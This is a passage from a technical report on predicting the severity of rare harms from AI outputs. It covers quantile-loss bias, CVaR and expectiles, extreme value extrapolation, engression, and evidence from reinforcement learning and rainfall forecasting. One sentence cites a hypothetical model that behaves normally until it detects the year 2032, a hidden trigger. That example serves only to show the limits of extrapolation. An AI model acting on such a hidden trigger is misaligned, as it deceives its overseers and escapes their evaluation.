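
Errors in a predicted tail quantile can raise the exceedance rate even when they average to zero. Suppose severity is Pareto with α = 1.5, so that the 0.99 quantile is about 22, and a predictor gives half that value in half of its cases and 1.5 times that value in the rest. The average prediction is correct, but outcomes exceed the low predictions 2.8% of the time and the high ones 0.5% of the time, so the overall rate is 1.7% instead of 1%. Because the density falls in the tail, an underestimate adds more exceedances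 than an equally large overestimate prevents.

*Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for linear models fitted to linear data. If the model has d inputs and n training cases, and d/n is small, the share of new outcomes at or below the learned τ quantile is about τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n. With ten cases per input, a learned 0.9 quantile covers about 86% of outcomes, so about 14% exceed it instead of 10%. The result holds for any noise distribution with a smooth density. Errors in the model's constant term can raise or lower coverage, but errors in the weights on the inputs always lower it.

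The formula isn't reliable at extreme levels, because the proof covers a fixed level as d/n becomes small. With 100 cases per input, the formula implies that outcomes would exceed a predicted 0.999 quantile about 0.6% of the time, six times the intended rate, but d/n is then ten times the tail probability. The bias can be much worse for flexible models. On real data, Bai and colleagues found severe under-coverage with neural networks. They also proved that if a linear model has far more inputs than training cases, and the noise is symmetric and light-tailed, training can end in a solution that fits every label exactly. About half of new outcomes then exceed the prediction, whatever τ is.

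This extreme case explains a risk for large networks trained on small safety datasets. If a median head and a 0.999 head both reproduce every training label, they give the same predictions on those cases, and the quantile level in the loss no longer has any effect. Developers can stop training early, or use held-out labels to shift the predictions afterwards. The second method, called conformal prediction, corrects the exceedance rate on average over all inputs, but it needs at least 999 held-out labels for the 0.999 quantile.

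### Outcomes beyond the quantile

Quantiles are insensitive to the size of extreme labels, which keeps those labels from distorting the estimate but also hides how bad they are. Suppose 98% of outcomes have severity 0, 1% have severity 10, and the last 1% have severity 12 in one system and 10,000 in another. The 0.99 quantile is 10 in both systems, although the means are 0.22 and 100.1. A 0.999 head would separate the two systems, but it would still miss a difference confined to the worst 0.05% of outcomes.

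In this example F is exactly 0.99 from 10 up to the worst severity, so every prediction in that range has the same expected quantile loss. In the second system, a prediction of 9,000 has the same expected loss as a prediction of 10. In a sample of 10,000 labels, the sample quantile is about equally likely to be 10 or 10,000, because it is 10,000 if more than 100 labels are catastrophic and 10 if fewer are. If the estimate of a high quantile jumps between training runs, the cause may be a gap of this kind in the distribution.

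Averaging many quantiles doesn't recover the mean either. The mean is the average of the quantiles at all levels between 0 and 1, so a developer might try to approximate it with the average of the heads. If severity is Pareto with α = 1.5, the 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95 average about 2.18, while the true mean is 3. The missing part comes mostly from outcomes above the highest level. More heads help slowly, and less so when the tail is heavier:

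| Tail exponent α | Average of 19 quantiles, 0.05 to 0.95 | Average of 999 quantiles, 0.001 to 0.999 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 11 |

These figures assume that every head is perfectly accurate, so the error comes from leaving out the top of the distribution. A developer who needs an expected harm, for instance to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, has to add an estimate of that part from another source.

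### Quantiles of yes-or-no labels

Many safety datasets record only whether an output was harmful (1) or harmless (0). If a prompt leads to harm with probability p, the quantile at level τ is 1 if p is greater than 1 − τ and 0 if it is smaller. A 0.99 head therefore outputs 1 both for a prompt that causes harm half the time and for one that causes harm 2% of the time.

Training can't do better because the expected loss is linear in the prediction. For a prediction r between 0 and 1, the expected loss is τp(1 − r) + (1 − τ)(1 − p)r, which has slope 1 − τ − p. Unless p is exactly 1 − τ, the minimum is at r = 0 or r = 1, and an intermediate prediction means only that the network has not finished fitting or cannot tell some prompts apart. The slope is also tiny when p is close to 1 − τ. For a prompt with p = 1.1% and τ = 0.99, it is −0.001, so training barely separates that prompt from one with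 a risk of 0.9%.

Adding heads at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 divides prompts into four ranges of risk, but the predictor can't rank prompts within a range. The lowest range covers every risk under 0.1%, where most prompts belong. Logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, suits this task better because it is lowest on average when the predictor outputs the prompt's actual probability of harm. When harm is scored from 0 to 3, a quantile head has the same weakness, since it gives a single level rather than the probability of reaching each one.

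### When a lower loss means worse quantiles

Even with continuous labels, a predictor with a lower quantile loss can have worse average calibration, meaning that the share of outcomes below its predictions is further from the target quantile level. Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any predictor with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, another predictor has a lower quantile loss on that dataset and worse calibration.

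*Beyond Pinball Loss* proves this by changing a single prediction. Suppose a model predicts the 0.9 quantile for each of 100 cases, and exactly ten outcomes exceed their predictions. One of those ten outcomes is 20 and its prediction is 10, which gives a loss of 9. Raising the prediction to 65 puts it 45 above the outcome and halves the loss to 4.5, but now only nine outcomes exceed their predictions. The model must be flexible enough to change this prediction without affecting the others. The result doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the true quantiles still have the lowest expected loss on new data. The proposition is about overfitting, and large networks are flexible enough for it to matter.

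An experiment with artificial data suggests that the problem also affects cases outside the training set. As training went on, the quantile loss on test data kept falling while calibration on the same data got worse. The predicted distributions became narrower than the true noise, which made their high quantiles too low. Bai and colleagues found an error in the same direction.

Chung and colleagues proposed a loss that measures calibration directly and penalizes needlessly wide predictions. They compared it with the quantile loss on eight standard datasets, measuring the average gap between the intended and actual share of outcomes below each quantile. When both methods used ordinary random batches, the new loss had a smaller gap on seven of the eight datasets. On data about the strength of concrete, its gap was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the quantile loss. Drawing batches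 from groups of similar inputs reduced the quantile loss's gap on seven datasets, including to 7.1 points on the concrete data, so part of its calibration error comes from how training batches are drawn.

The interval score, another of their alternatives, is a weighted form of the quantile loss. For an interval that should contain all but a fraction a of outcomes, the score equals the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends, multiplied by 2/a. Training on many intervals is therefore quantile training with more weight on extreme levels. The interval score produced a smaller calibration gap than the quantile loss on seven of the eight datasets, which suggests that the weighting of levels matters a good deal.

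We can learn little about the far tail from this evidence, because the measure gives equal weight to all levels between 0 and 1. Outcomes should exceed the 0.999 quantile 0.1% of the time. If they exceed it 1% of the time, ten times too often, the gap is only 0.9 percentage points, and the measure averages it with the gaps at many other levels. A method could therefore have excellent overall calibration and still fail at the levels that matter for rare harm.

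### Other ways to learn about the tail

Choosing a loss largely means choosing between measuring the worst outcomes and limiting their influence on training. The table shows five targets applied to the two systems above, where the worst 1% of outcomes have severity 12 in one system and 10,000 in the other.

| Training target | Worst severity 12 | Worst severity 10,000 | Limit on the gradient of one label |
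|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.22 | 100.1 | No |
| 0.99 quantile | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 12 | 10,000 | No, unless the loss is modified |
| 0.99 expectile | 7.4 | 5,000 | No |
| Probability of a severity above 100 | 0 | 1% | Yes |

CVaR measures the average harm beyond the quantile, which the quantile itself leaves out. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* that the bank regulators on the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk, a quantile, with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, as their standard measure of market risk. But no loss function has CVaR alone as its unique best prediction. *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework* (2017) calls this unsurprising because CVaR is defined in terms of the quantile. Loss functions do exist for the two together, and *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite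 Model Regression* (2021) extends them to three targets: the quantile, the average below it and the average above it. Weighting those two averages by τ and 1 − τ gives the overall mean, so a predictor with these three outputs would recover what 19 quantile heads miss.

Joint losses are not convex, so training a large network on them can get stuck in poor solutions. Yu and colleagues therefore train in two steps, which are adapted here to high severities. The first step trains a network to predict the quantile q with the ordinary quantile loss. The second replaces each label Y with q + max(Y − q, 0)/(1 − τ) and trains another network to predict the mean of these new labels, which is the CVaR. In the first system above, where q = 10, an outcome of 12 becomes 210 and every other outcome becomes 10, so the mean is 12, which is the correct CVaR.

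Small errors in the first step hardly affect the second. For Pareto severities with α = 1.5, a 0.99 quantile that is 10% too high changes the CVaR by only about 0.2%. The heavy tail is a bigger problem because the new labels magnify it. In the second system, an outcome of 10,000 becomes a label of 999,010. Yu and colleagues replace squared error with the Huber loss, which limits the gradient because it is quadratic for small errors but linear beyond a threshold. They prove that the Huber loss is more reliable than squared error under heavy-tailed noise.

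The Huber loss brings back clipping's problem of choosing a threshold. A low threshold underestimates the CVaR because it reduces the influence of the largest labels, and a high threshold lets single labels dominate again. Yu and colleagues raise the threshold as the dataset grows. Their practical rule sets it at about eight standard deviations of the tail errors for 10,000 labels. When α is below 2, the true standard deviation is infinite, so its estimate and the resulting threshold depend on the few worst labels in the sample. When α is 1 or less, the CVaR itself is infinite, so the method cannot estimate it.

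Expectiles are a compromise between means and quantiles. They minimise a squared error weighted by τ when the outcome is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. They need only one loss function, and they respond to the size of the worst outcomes. In the two systems above, the 0.99 expectiles are 7.4 and about 5,000. But the gradient grows with the error, so extreme labels can dominate as they do for the mean. Expectiles are also harder to interpret and check than quantiles, because the share of outcomes above a given expectile isn't fixed. For the 0.99 expectile, it is 2% in the first system and 1% in the second.

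A binned distribution avoids several of these problems. The developer divides severity into ranges, such as exactly 0, up to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and above 1,000, and the network predicts the probability of each range. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct range. Its gradient with respect to each of the network's raw outputs has a magnitude of at most 1, so an enormous severity has no special influence. The network still learns that the second system produces outcomes above 1,000 and the first does not. With only two ranges, harmful and harmless, the method becomes ordinary training on yes-or-no labels and estimates p itself.

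Rare outcomes are still rare after binning. If one outcome in 1,000 falls in the top range, 10,000 labels contain about ten examples of it, and an estimate of that range's probability is typically off by about 30%. The usual loss also ignores the distance between ranges. When the correct range is the top one, the loss is the same whether the misplaced probability goes to the range just below or to "harmless". The top range has no upper limit, so an estimate of average severity depends on the value the developer assigns to that range. If 1% of outcomes are above 1,000, they add 20 to the mean at an assumed severity of 2,000, and 100 at 10,000.

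## Whether predicting a distribution helps on inputs and severities not seen in training

If the input fully determines severity, every conditional quantile equals the conditional mean, so quantile training adds no information and every quantile head would learn the same function. More data wouldn't help, which makes this the strongest theoretical doubt about the approach. Some safety datasets come close to this case. If an automatic rater always gives the same text the same score, and the predictor takes that text as input, the labels have no randomness given the input.

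Any gain would then have to come from the training process. Limiting each label's gradient could make optimisation steadier, but it also slows learning when severe outcomes are predictable, as they are here. Extra heads might also improve the features in the shared layers. Early in training, when the network doesn't yet distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones, an upper head can lower its loss by separating prompts that sometimes have bad outcomes from those that never do. No theorem guarantees this improvement, and high quantile heads only weakly influence the shared layers, which limits any such benefit.

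### Prompts that look the same to the predictor

The best reply to this doubt is that real predictors have limited features. A predictor may be too small to detect a subtle cue, or it may receive only the prompt, with no information about who the user is or which tools an AI agent can use. It then gives the same prediction for prompts with different outcomes.

Suppose a predictor can't distinguish the prompts within each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, every prompt leads to severity 1. In the second, 980 prompts lead to severity 0 and 20 lead to severity 50. Both groups have a mean of 1, but the 0.99 quantile is 1 in the first group and 50 in the second. The second group's quantile is high because some of its prompts ended badly, even though the outcome of each prompt was certain. A new prompt that resembles this group gets the same high prediction, even if the training data contain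 nothing identical to it. This is the most credible way quantile training could help with rare harmful inputs.

The benefit depends on how many of the similar prompts lead to harm. If only five of the 1,000 lead to severity 50, the 0.99 quantile is 0, while the mean is 0.25 and still gives some warning. The benefit also shrinks as predictors improve. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. In the mixed group, the outcome is random given only the prompt, but it might be certain given the user's medical history as well. A network that memorises every training label also loses the benefit.

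### Spread is not unfamiliarity

A wide gap between the median and the 0.99 quantile means that outcomes varied among similar training cases, not that the input is unfamiliar. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the need to separate the two to the use of machine learning where safety matters.

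How much outcomes vary is separate from how well a predictor can estimate that variation. With 10,000 labels for similar medical questions, a predictor can estimate the spread of outcomes well, even if it is wide. A request in a language missing from the training data may have a certain outcome, but the predictor has no basis for estimating any of its quantiles. The quantile loss adds up errors on training cases only, so it doesn't directly constrain predictions elsewhere. The median head and the 0.999 head might both output 0 for the request in the missing language, and the lack of a gap would look like confidence.

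Methods that need both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty estimate them separately. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) uses one network for all the quantiles and adds "orthonormal certificates" to detect unfamiliar inputs. These are varied functions trained to output zero on every training case, so a value far from zero suggests that an input is new. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (2020), which keeps a controlled system within predicted bounds, adds a similar output to its quantile network and widens the bounds when that output indicates an unfamiliar input. The method depends on that output being well calibrated. *CLEAR* (2025) also uses quantile regression only for aleatoric uncertainty. A severity predictor needs a similar addition, so that a low 0.999 quantile on an unfamiliar prompt isn't treated as evidence of safety.

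### Severities beyond the largest label

An ordinary sample quantile can't be higher than the largest label. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, illustrate the problem with samples of 1,000 outcomes. The estimates are clearly biased at quantile levels above 0.999, where the expected number of outcomes above the quantile, n(1 − τ), is below 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare extremes, offers a way past the largest label. For a wide class of distributions, outcomes above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

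P(Y > y) ≈ P(Y > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess over u, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail thins. A positive shape means a heavy tail with exponent α = 1/ξ. At ξ = 0, the last factor becomes e^(−(y − u)/σ), which gives an exponential tail. A negative shape means severity has a maximum of u − σ/ξ.

To extend a quantile from level τ0 to a higher level τ, let u be the quantile Q(τ0), so that P(Y > u) is 1 − τ0. Then set the left side of the approximation to 1 − τ and solve for y:

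Q(τ) = Q(τ0) + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ0)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1]

At ξ = 0, the formula becomes Q(τ0) + σ × log((1 − τ0)/(1 − τ)).

Suppose the 0.99 quantile is 10 and the scale is 5. Outcomes exceed the 0.9999 quantile a hundredth as often as the 0.99 quantile, so the ratio in the formula is 100. With a shape of 0.5, the 0.9999 quantile is 10 + 10 × (√100 − 1) = 100. Other shapes give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | Tail | 0.999 quantile | 0.9999 quantile | 0.99999 quantile |
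|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Maximum of 35 | 19 | 25 | 29 |
| 0 | Exponential | 22 | 33 | 45 |
| 0.2 | Heavy, α = 5 | 25 | 48 | 85 |
| 0.5 | Heavy, α = 2 | 32 | 100 | 316 |

The forecasts are fairly close at the 0.999 quantile, which about ten labels in a dataset of 10,000 exceed. They differ by a factor of more than ten at the 0.99999 quantile, which probably none of the labels exceed. About 100 labels lie above the 0.99 quantile. If the true shape is 0.2, an estimate of it from 100 exceedances has a standard error of about 0.12, and the resulting forecast of the 0.9999 quantile has a standard error of about 9. These errors are tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the approximation is exact and that all 10,000 outcomes come from one distribution.

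The formula also gives the average harm above the highest quantile level, which quantile heads don't measure. If ξ is below 1, outcomes above the threshold exceed it by σ/(1 − ξ) on average. In the example, the CVaR for the worst 1% is 15 if ξ is 0, about 16 if ξ is 0.2 and 20 if ξ is 0.5.

A more serious risk is that the worst outcomes arise differently from the bad outcomes in the data. Suppose the tail above 10 is exponential with scale 5, except that one outcome in 100,000 is an accident of severity 10,000. About 90% of samples of 10,000 labels would contain no such accident and would suggest a thin tail. From such a sample, the formula would put the level exceeded once in a million outcomes at about 56, when the true value is 10,000. The theorem still holds, because it describes what happens above a high enough threshold, but the data don't show that 10 is too low.

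### Tails that depend on the input

Extreme quantile regression applies extreme value theory to conditional quantiles. *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) developed the theory for linear models. It covers the lower tail, but reversing the sign of the outcome gives the same results for the upper tail. One of its motivating examples is a study of birthweights, in which smoking and a lack of prenatal care lowered the lowest quantiles much more than the middle ones. Severity predictions might show a similar pattern for an AI agent's permission to email thousands of people, which may hardly affect the typical outcome but make the worst ones much worse.

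The distribution of a quantile estimate's errors depends on how many labels lie beyond the quantile. If that number keeps growing with the dataset, the errors are approximately normal. If the quantile level rises so fast as the dataset grows that only a handful of labels ever lie beyond it, the errors follow a different distribution, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, review methods based on extreme value approximations, which are more accurate in the tails and allow corrections for bias.

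Chernozhukov's main assumption is that, after subtracting a linear function of the inputs, the tails for all inputs have the same form apart from a constant factor. All prompts would then share one shape parameter ξ, so 100 kinds of prompt with one exceedance each would provide 100 exceedances for estimating it. The assumption is doubtful for harm in general, because tail exponents probably differ between kinds of harm. A developer would have to group harms by how they spread before pooling their data.

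Pasche and Engelke replace the linear model with neural networks and let the tail depend on the input. They start with an ordinary quantile method that predicts a moderately high quantile for each case, such as the 0.9 quantile. The model that makes each prediction must not have seen that case in training, since overfitting would distort the exceedances. They then keep only the cases whose outcomes exceeded the prediction and record each excess z. A second network reads the input and the predicted quantile, and outputs a scale and a shape. Its loss is minus the log-likelihood of the generalised Pareto distribution:

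log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) × log(1 + ξz/σ)

Putting the scale and shape into the extrapolation formula gives any higher quantile for that input.

This loss is a compromise between squared error and the quantile loss. It depends on how far an outcome exceeds the threshold, but for a heavy tail it grows only logarithmically with the excess. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5, the loss is 2.8 for an excess of 5 and 26 for an excess of 35,000. The network can therefore learn from the size of the worst labels without one label outweighing all the others.

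The method's threshold must be high enough for the generalised Pareto approximation to be accurate, but low enough to leave sufficient exceedances to learn from. Developers can't choose it by comparing losses, because each threshold produces a different set of exceedances, so they usually check whether the results stay stable as the threshold changes. Pasche and Engelke suggest restricting the shape parameter to a range such as −0.5 to 0.7, which they say covers almost all practical cases. But the power law that Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber incidents has α = 0.74, or a shape of about 1.35, so a severity predictor restricted to that range could badly underestimate such a tail.

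Engelke (2023), in *Machine learning beyond the data range*, distinguishes predicting extreme quantiles from predicting outcomes for inputs outside the training range. Extreme quantile regression does only the first. If the training data contain no prompts about laboratory equipment, the networks will still output a scale and a shape for such a prompt, but extreme value theory gives no reason to trust those values.

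### Learning about new inputs from the spread of outcomes

The distribution of outcomes for familiar inputs contains information about unfamiliar ones if the noise acts on the input before the input is converted to severity. Suppose a single number x measures how dangerous a request is, and the training data cover values up to 2. Severity is 10^(x + η), where η is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. At x = 2, severities range from 10 to 1,000, with a median of 100. At x = 3, the median is 1,000, the same as the worst outcome at x = 2, so the worst outcomes of familiar requests can be used to estimate the typical outcome of more dangerous ones.

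In a pre-additive noise model, Y = g(X + η), noise shifts the input before the function g acts on it. Most regression models assume post-additive noise, Y = g(X) + η, where the outcomes at x = 2 are scattered around g(2) and contain no information about g(3).

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) introduces a method that uses pre-additive noise. A network reads the input together with a random number and outputs one simulated outcome, so repeated runs produce a distribution. The loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same input. Without the subtracted term, the network would do best by always giving the median. For outcomes that are single numbers, this loss equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels, so the loss alone doesn't set engression apart from a network with many quantile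 heads. Engression differs mainly in using a single function g and a single noise distribution to fit the outcomes at every input.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, this structure determines g beyond the largest training input x_max, up to x_max + η_max, where η_max is the largest possible noise. The proof requires the model to be correct, the noise to be symmetric, and g to be smooth, nonlinear and always increasing or always decreasing. Under the same conditions, separate quantile heads can be wrong by any amount outside the training range. Any increasing function that matches the true median up to x = 2 has the same loss, whatever its value at x = 3, because nothing makes the median head at x = 3 agree with the top quantile at x = 2. A network with the pre-additive form still has this problem if it learns only one quantile.

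Engression's gain over median regression depends on the noise. If the slope of g is at most L, then at a distance δ beyond the training range, median regression leaves an uncertainty of L × δ. Engression reduces this by L × min(δ, η_max), where η_max is the largest value the noise can take. When the input fully determines severity, η_max is 0 and engression doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

The gain is also smallest for the high quantiles, which matter most for rare harm. Engression predicts the α-quantile correctly only up to x = x_max + η_max − Q_α(η), where Q_α(η) is the α-quantile of the noise. In the example, this limit is x = 3 for the median, 2.2 for the 0.9 quantile and only 2.02 for the 0.99 quantile. At x = 3, the 0.99 quantile is about 9,550, but no outcome in the training range exceeds 1,000. Engression can therefore predict the typical severity of unusually dangerous requests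 much better than their worst outcomes. Unbounded noise removes the limit in theory, but any real dataset has a largest noise value.

If the noise is post-additive, engression tends towards a straight line, at least in the simple case that Shen and Meinshausen analyse. Suppose the noise is added to x + x² and the training inputs are 1 and 2. With enough data, the fitted line is 4x − 2, which gives 38 at x = 10, while the true value is 110. A line is much safer than an arbitrary curve, but it underestimates harm that accelerates. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) propose an alternative that can handle post-additive noise. Their method transforms the data, assumes a simple relationship between inputs and outcomes at the edge of the training range, and extends that relationship outwards.

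### Whether the noise assumption fits text and harm

For some harms, pre-additive noise is a natural assumption. Suppose a chatbot recommends too much of a medicine. The size of the overdose and the frailty of the user might add up, with harm rising steeply as the total grows. A frail user who takes a moderate overdose would then suffer about as much harm as a healthy user who takes a large one, so the worst results of moderately bad advice would give some information about the typical results of worse advice.

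Other sources of variation don't fit. Disagreement between raters is closer to post-additive noise, because it changes the score after the harm has happened. A sudden change in a model's behaviour is an even harder case. If a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, as in Hilton's example, the spread of outcomes in earlier years contains no information about what it will do then.

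Harm may also stop rising as requests become more dangerous. If an AI system refuses the most openly harmful requests, severity rises with x until refusals begin, then falls. Shen and Meinshausen note that g needs to be monotone only within η_max of the edge of the training range, but a predictor meant for unusually harmful requests has to work where refusals are likely to begin. Capped labels also violate the monotonicity assumption, because g becomes flat once outcomes reach the top of the scale.

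Text is also harder to handle because most of the theory covers one input variable, while a predictor's internal representation of a prompt may have thousands. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) note in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* that in so many dimensions, most new points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Nearly every new prompt, even a harmless one, therefore requires some extrapolation.

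Šola and colleagues study new combinations of familiar inputs, such as two drugs that researchers have tested only separately, and report that engression predicts their effects poorly. Their own model adds up a separate effect for each input and one or more interaction terms, each a function of a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The sum of the interaction terms must either always rise or always fall as the noise increases. In the case of harm from AI outputs, the training data might include conversations about medicine doses and conversations with suicidal users, but none in which a suicidal user asks about doses. The model could predict the severity of that combination only if the two dangers combine in the way it assumes, and the training data can't confirm that they do.

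*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to text. In both training and use, the method picks random words from the preceding text and inserts synonyms for them at random positions before the language model predicts the next token. The paper reports better predictions on unfamiliar text. But the method adds this noise deliberately, so the results don't show that the harm from a given prompt naturally varies as if the prompt had been slightly different. Small changes in wording may also matter more for severity than for the next token. For example, inserting "murder" as a synonym for "kill" could make a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program look dangerous.

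Developers can check the noise assumption using the data they have. In the example with x up to 2, they could train engression only on requests up to x = 1, where the worst outcome is 100, and see whether it predicts a median of 100 at x = 2. This requires labels in natural units and many outcomes for similar requests. Developers shouldn't rely on engression for more dangerous requests if the prediction fails, and even if it succeeds, the relationship could still fail to hold beyond x = 2.

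## Experiments outside language models

Researchers have compared predictors of an average with predictors of quantiles or whole distributions in reinforcement learning, ordinary regression and weather forecasting. Some experiments measure how well each method estimates the average and others measure how well it finds extremes, and a method can do well at one task and badly at the other.

### Quantiles of returns in reinforcement learning

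In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward. The return is the total future reward from a situation, usually with later rewards counting for less, and a low return corresponds to high severity. Agents traditionally learn the mean return. In 2018, Dabney and colleagues introduced two methods that learn the return's distribution. QR-DQN has one output per quantile level, and implicit quantile networks take the level as an input.

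*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) follows the QR-DQN approach. The QR-DQN loss squares errors below a cutoff, making it an expectile loss for small errors, so its outputs only approximate quantiles. An agent that knows the distribution of returns can choose actions by their CVaR instead of their mean. Moghimi and Ku warn that doing this separately at every step can produce a poor plan, because improving the worst 10% of returns from a later situation may not improve the worst 10% from the start. A severity predictor that scores each action of an AI agent separately would have the same problem.

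QR-DQN uses a neural network, so any improvement could come from the way the network learns. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, replaced the network with a table that had a separate entry for each situation. Their baseline was temporal-difference learning, which moves its estimate of the mean a fraction of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. They compared this with a method that learned 128 quantiles for each situation and averaged them to estimate the mean.

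The experiments compared the quantile method with the baseline on nine small tasks, which combined three kinds of transition between situations with three kinds of reward (fixed, normally distributed or exponentially distributed). Accuracy was measured by the squared error in the estimated mean return after 1,000 updates, averaged over 1,000 runs. With each method at its best learning rate, the quantile method had lower error when rewards were exponentially distributed, and also when rewards were fixed and only the transitions were random. When neither was random, the baseline was far more accurate.

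An unusual reward can move an estimate of the mean a long way, but it moves a quantile estimate by at most the learning rate. However, averaging a limited number of quantiles to estimate the mean introduces bias. Rowland and colleagues prove that this bias disappears as the number of quantiles grows, though it may shrink more slowly when tails are heavier. For an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, the average of 128 evenly spaced quantiles is only about 0.3% below the true mean. For a Pareto distribution, the same average is about 10% too low when α = 1.5 and more than 50% too low when α = 1.1. The experiment therefore supports using quantiles for noisy outcomes with moderate tails, but it provides little evidence about estimating an average that depends on catastrophes.

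### Extra information or easier training

There are two main explanations for why a distributional loss improves a neural network's estimate of the mean. One is that predicting a distribution, which contains more information than an average, is a harder task that forces the network to learn better features. The other is that the loss is easier to optimise. Easier optimisation could help even if every input had one certain outcome, but it would give no particular reason to expect better severity estimates in rare, severe cases.

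In *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024), Imani, Luedemann and colleagues tried to separate the explanations. The histogram loss trains a network to predict a distribution over bins of equal width, but each label becomes a narrow normal curve centred on its value, which spreads some probability over neighbouring bins. If c_i is the curve's probability in bin i and h_i is the network's, the loss is −Σ c_i log h_i. The predicted mean is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the network's probabilities.

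The case for easier optimisation starts with the gradient, which has no fixed limit under squared error. Under the histogram loss, its upper bound depends on Σ|c_i − h_i|, which can't exceed 2 because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018), which introduced the histogram loss, had already suggested that stable gradients partly explain its strong performance.

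Imani and colleagues then used four regression datasets to test six possible reasons for the improvement, including better features, a smoother loss, resistance to corrupted labels and lower sensitivity to small changes in the input. They conclude that the benefit comes from optimisation rather than from modelling extra information.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) applied the histogram loss to reinforcement learning, in experiments on Atari games, chess, robotic manipulation and Wordle. Imani and colleagues report that this consistently improved results on many tasks and made large networks easier to use. In reinforcement learning, however, the training labels include the network's own changing predictions, so steadier optimisation may help less when severity labels are fixed.

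Rowland and colleagues' experiments complicate the dispute because they used a table, which has no shared features to improve and no network to optimise. The advantage of learning quantiles there came from handling random outcomes. But both lines of work trace part of the benefit to a limit on how far one label can move the predictor. This is a good reason to consider a distributional loss for an unstable severity predictor, but it isn't evidence that the predictor would learn more about rare harm.

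The histogram loss also needs adapting to handle heavy-tailed severities. Imani and colleagues prove that converting a label to a histogram shifts its mean by at most half the width of a bin, if the curve lies almost entirely within the histogram's range. With 100 equal bins from 0 to 10,000, the error could reach 50, which is far larger than most severities. Bins that widen as severity rises would keep the error small for mild cases.

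### Extreme rainfall

Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, report much larger gains, and these are in predicting extremes rather than averages. Their network takes daily weather data on a grid of about 25 km and predicts rainfall on a grid of about 4 km. They trained it separately for Florida, California and part of the Texas coast, using about 12,400 days between 1980 and 2013 for each. The quantile version has output heads for the 0.5, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles.

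The baseline uses the same network with a single output and minimises the absolute error, with up to 20 times more weight on wet days than on dry ones. It therefore estimates a weighted median. Najafi and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to predict heavy rain to this loss function rather than to a shortage of extreme examples. When they added 83 days of synthetic storms to the Florida training data, the number of cases the baseline found with at least 200 mm of rain rose only from 88 to 95 out of 2,111, where a case is one grid square on one day.

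Without synthetic data, the 0.999 head found 1,598 of those cases. A hit means that both the output and the actual rainfall exceeded 200 mm. The researchers also report the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index (SEDI), a skill score for rare events that equals 1 for a perfect forecast. SEDI depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so the published scores and the 11.6 million cases in the Florida test imply roughly how many false alarms each output raised:

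| Output | Hits among 2,111 cases | Approximate false alarms | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 140 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 quantile | 14 | 80 | 0.405 |
| 0.95 quantile | 899 | 1,900 | 0.831 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1,309 | 5,000 | 0.896 |
| 0.999 quantile | 1,598 | 17,000 | 0.932 |

The 0.999 head's false alarms are expected, because its output should exceed 200 mm whenever the chance of such rain is above 0.1%. A median should do so only when the chance is above 50%, so the jump from 88 hits to 1,598 largely reflects a lower threshold for raising an alarm. In Texas, hits rose from 2 to 8,776 out of 10,720, and the scores imply about 180,000 false alarms. In California, the 0.999 head found 534 of 537 cases, with at least 250,000 false alarms among 102 million cases overall.

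A fairer comparison would lower the baseline's alarm level, say to 60 mm, until it raised as many false alarms as the 0.999 head, and then compare the hits. SEDI, which accounts for false alarms, is still much higher for the upper heads. But it also rises steadily from one head to the next within the same network, so part of the improvement probably comes from the alarm level rather than better recognition of dangerous days. No baseline was trained on squared error, so the results don't show how a predictor of the mean would have done.

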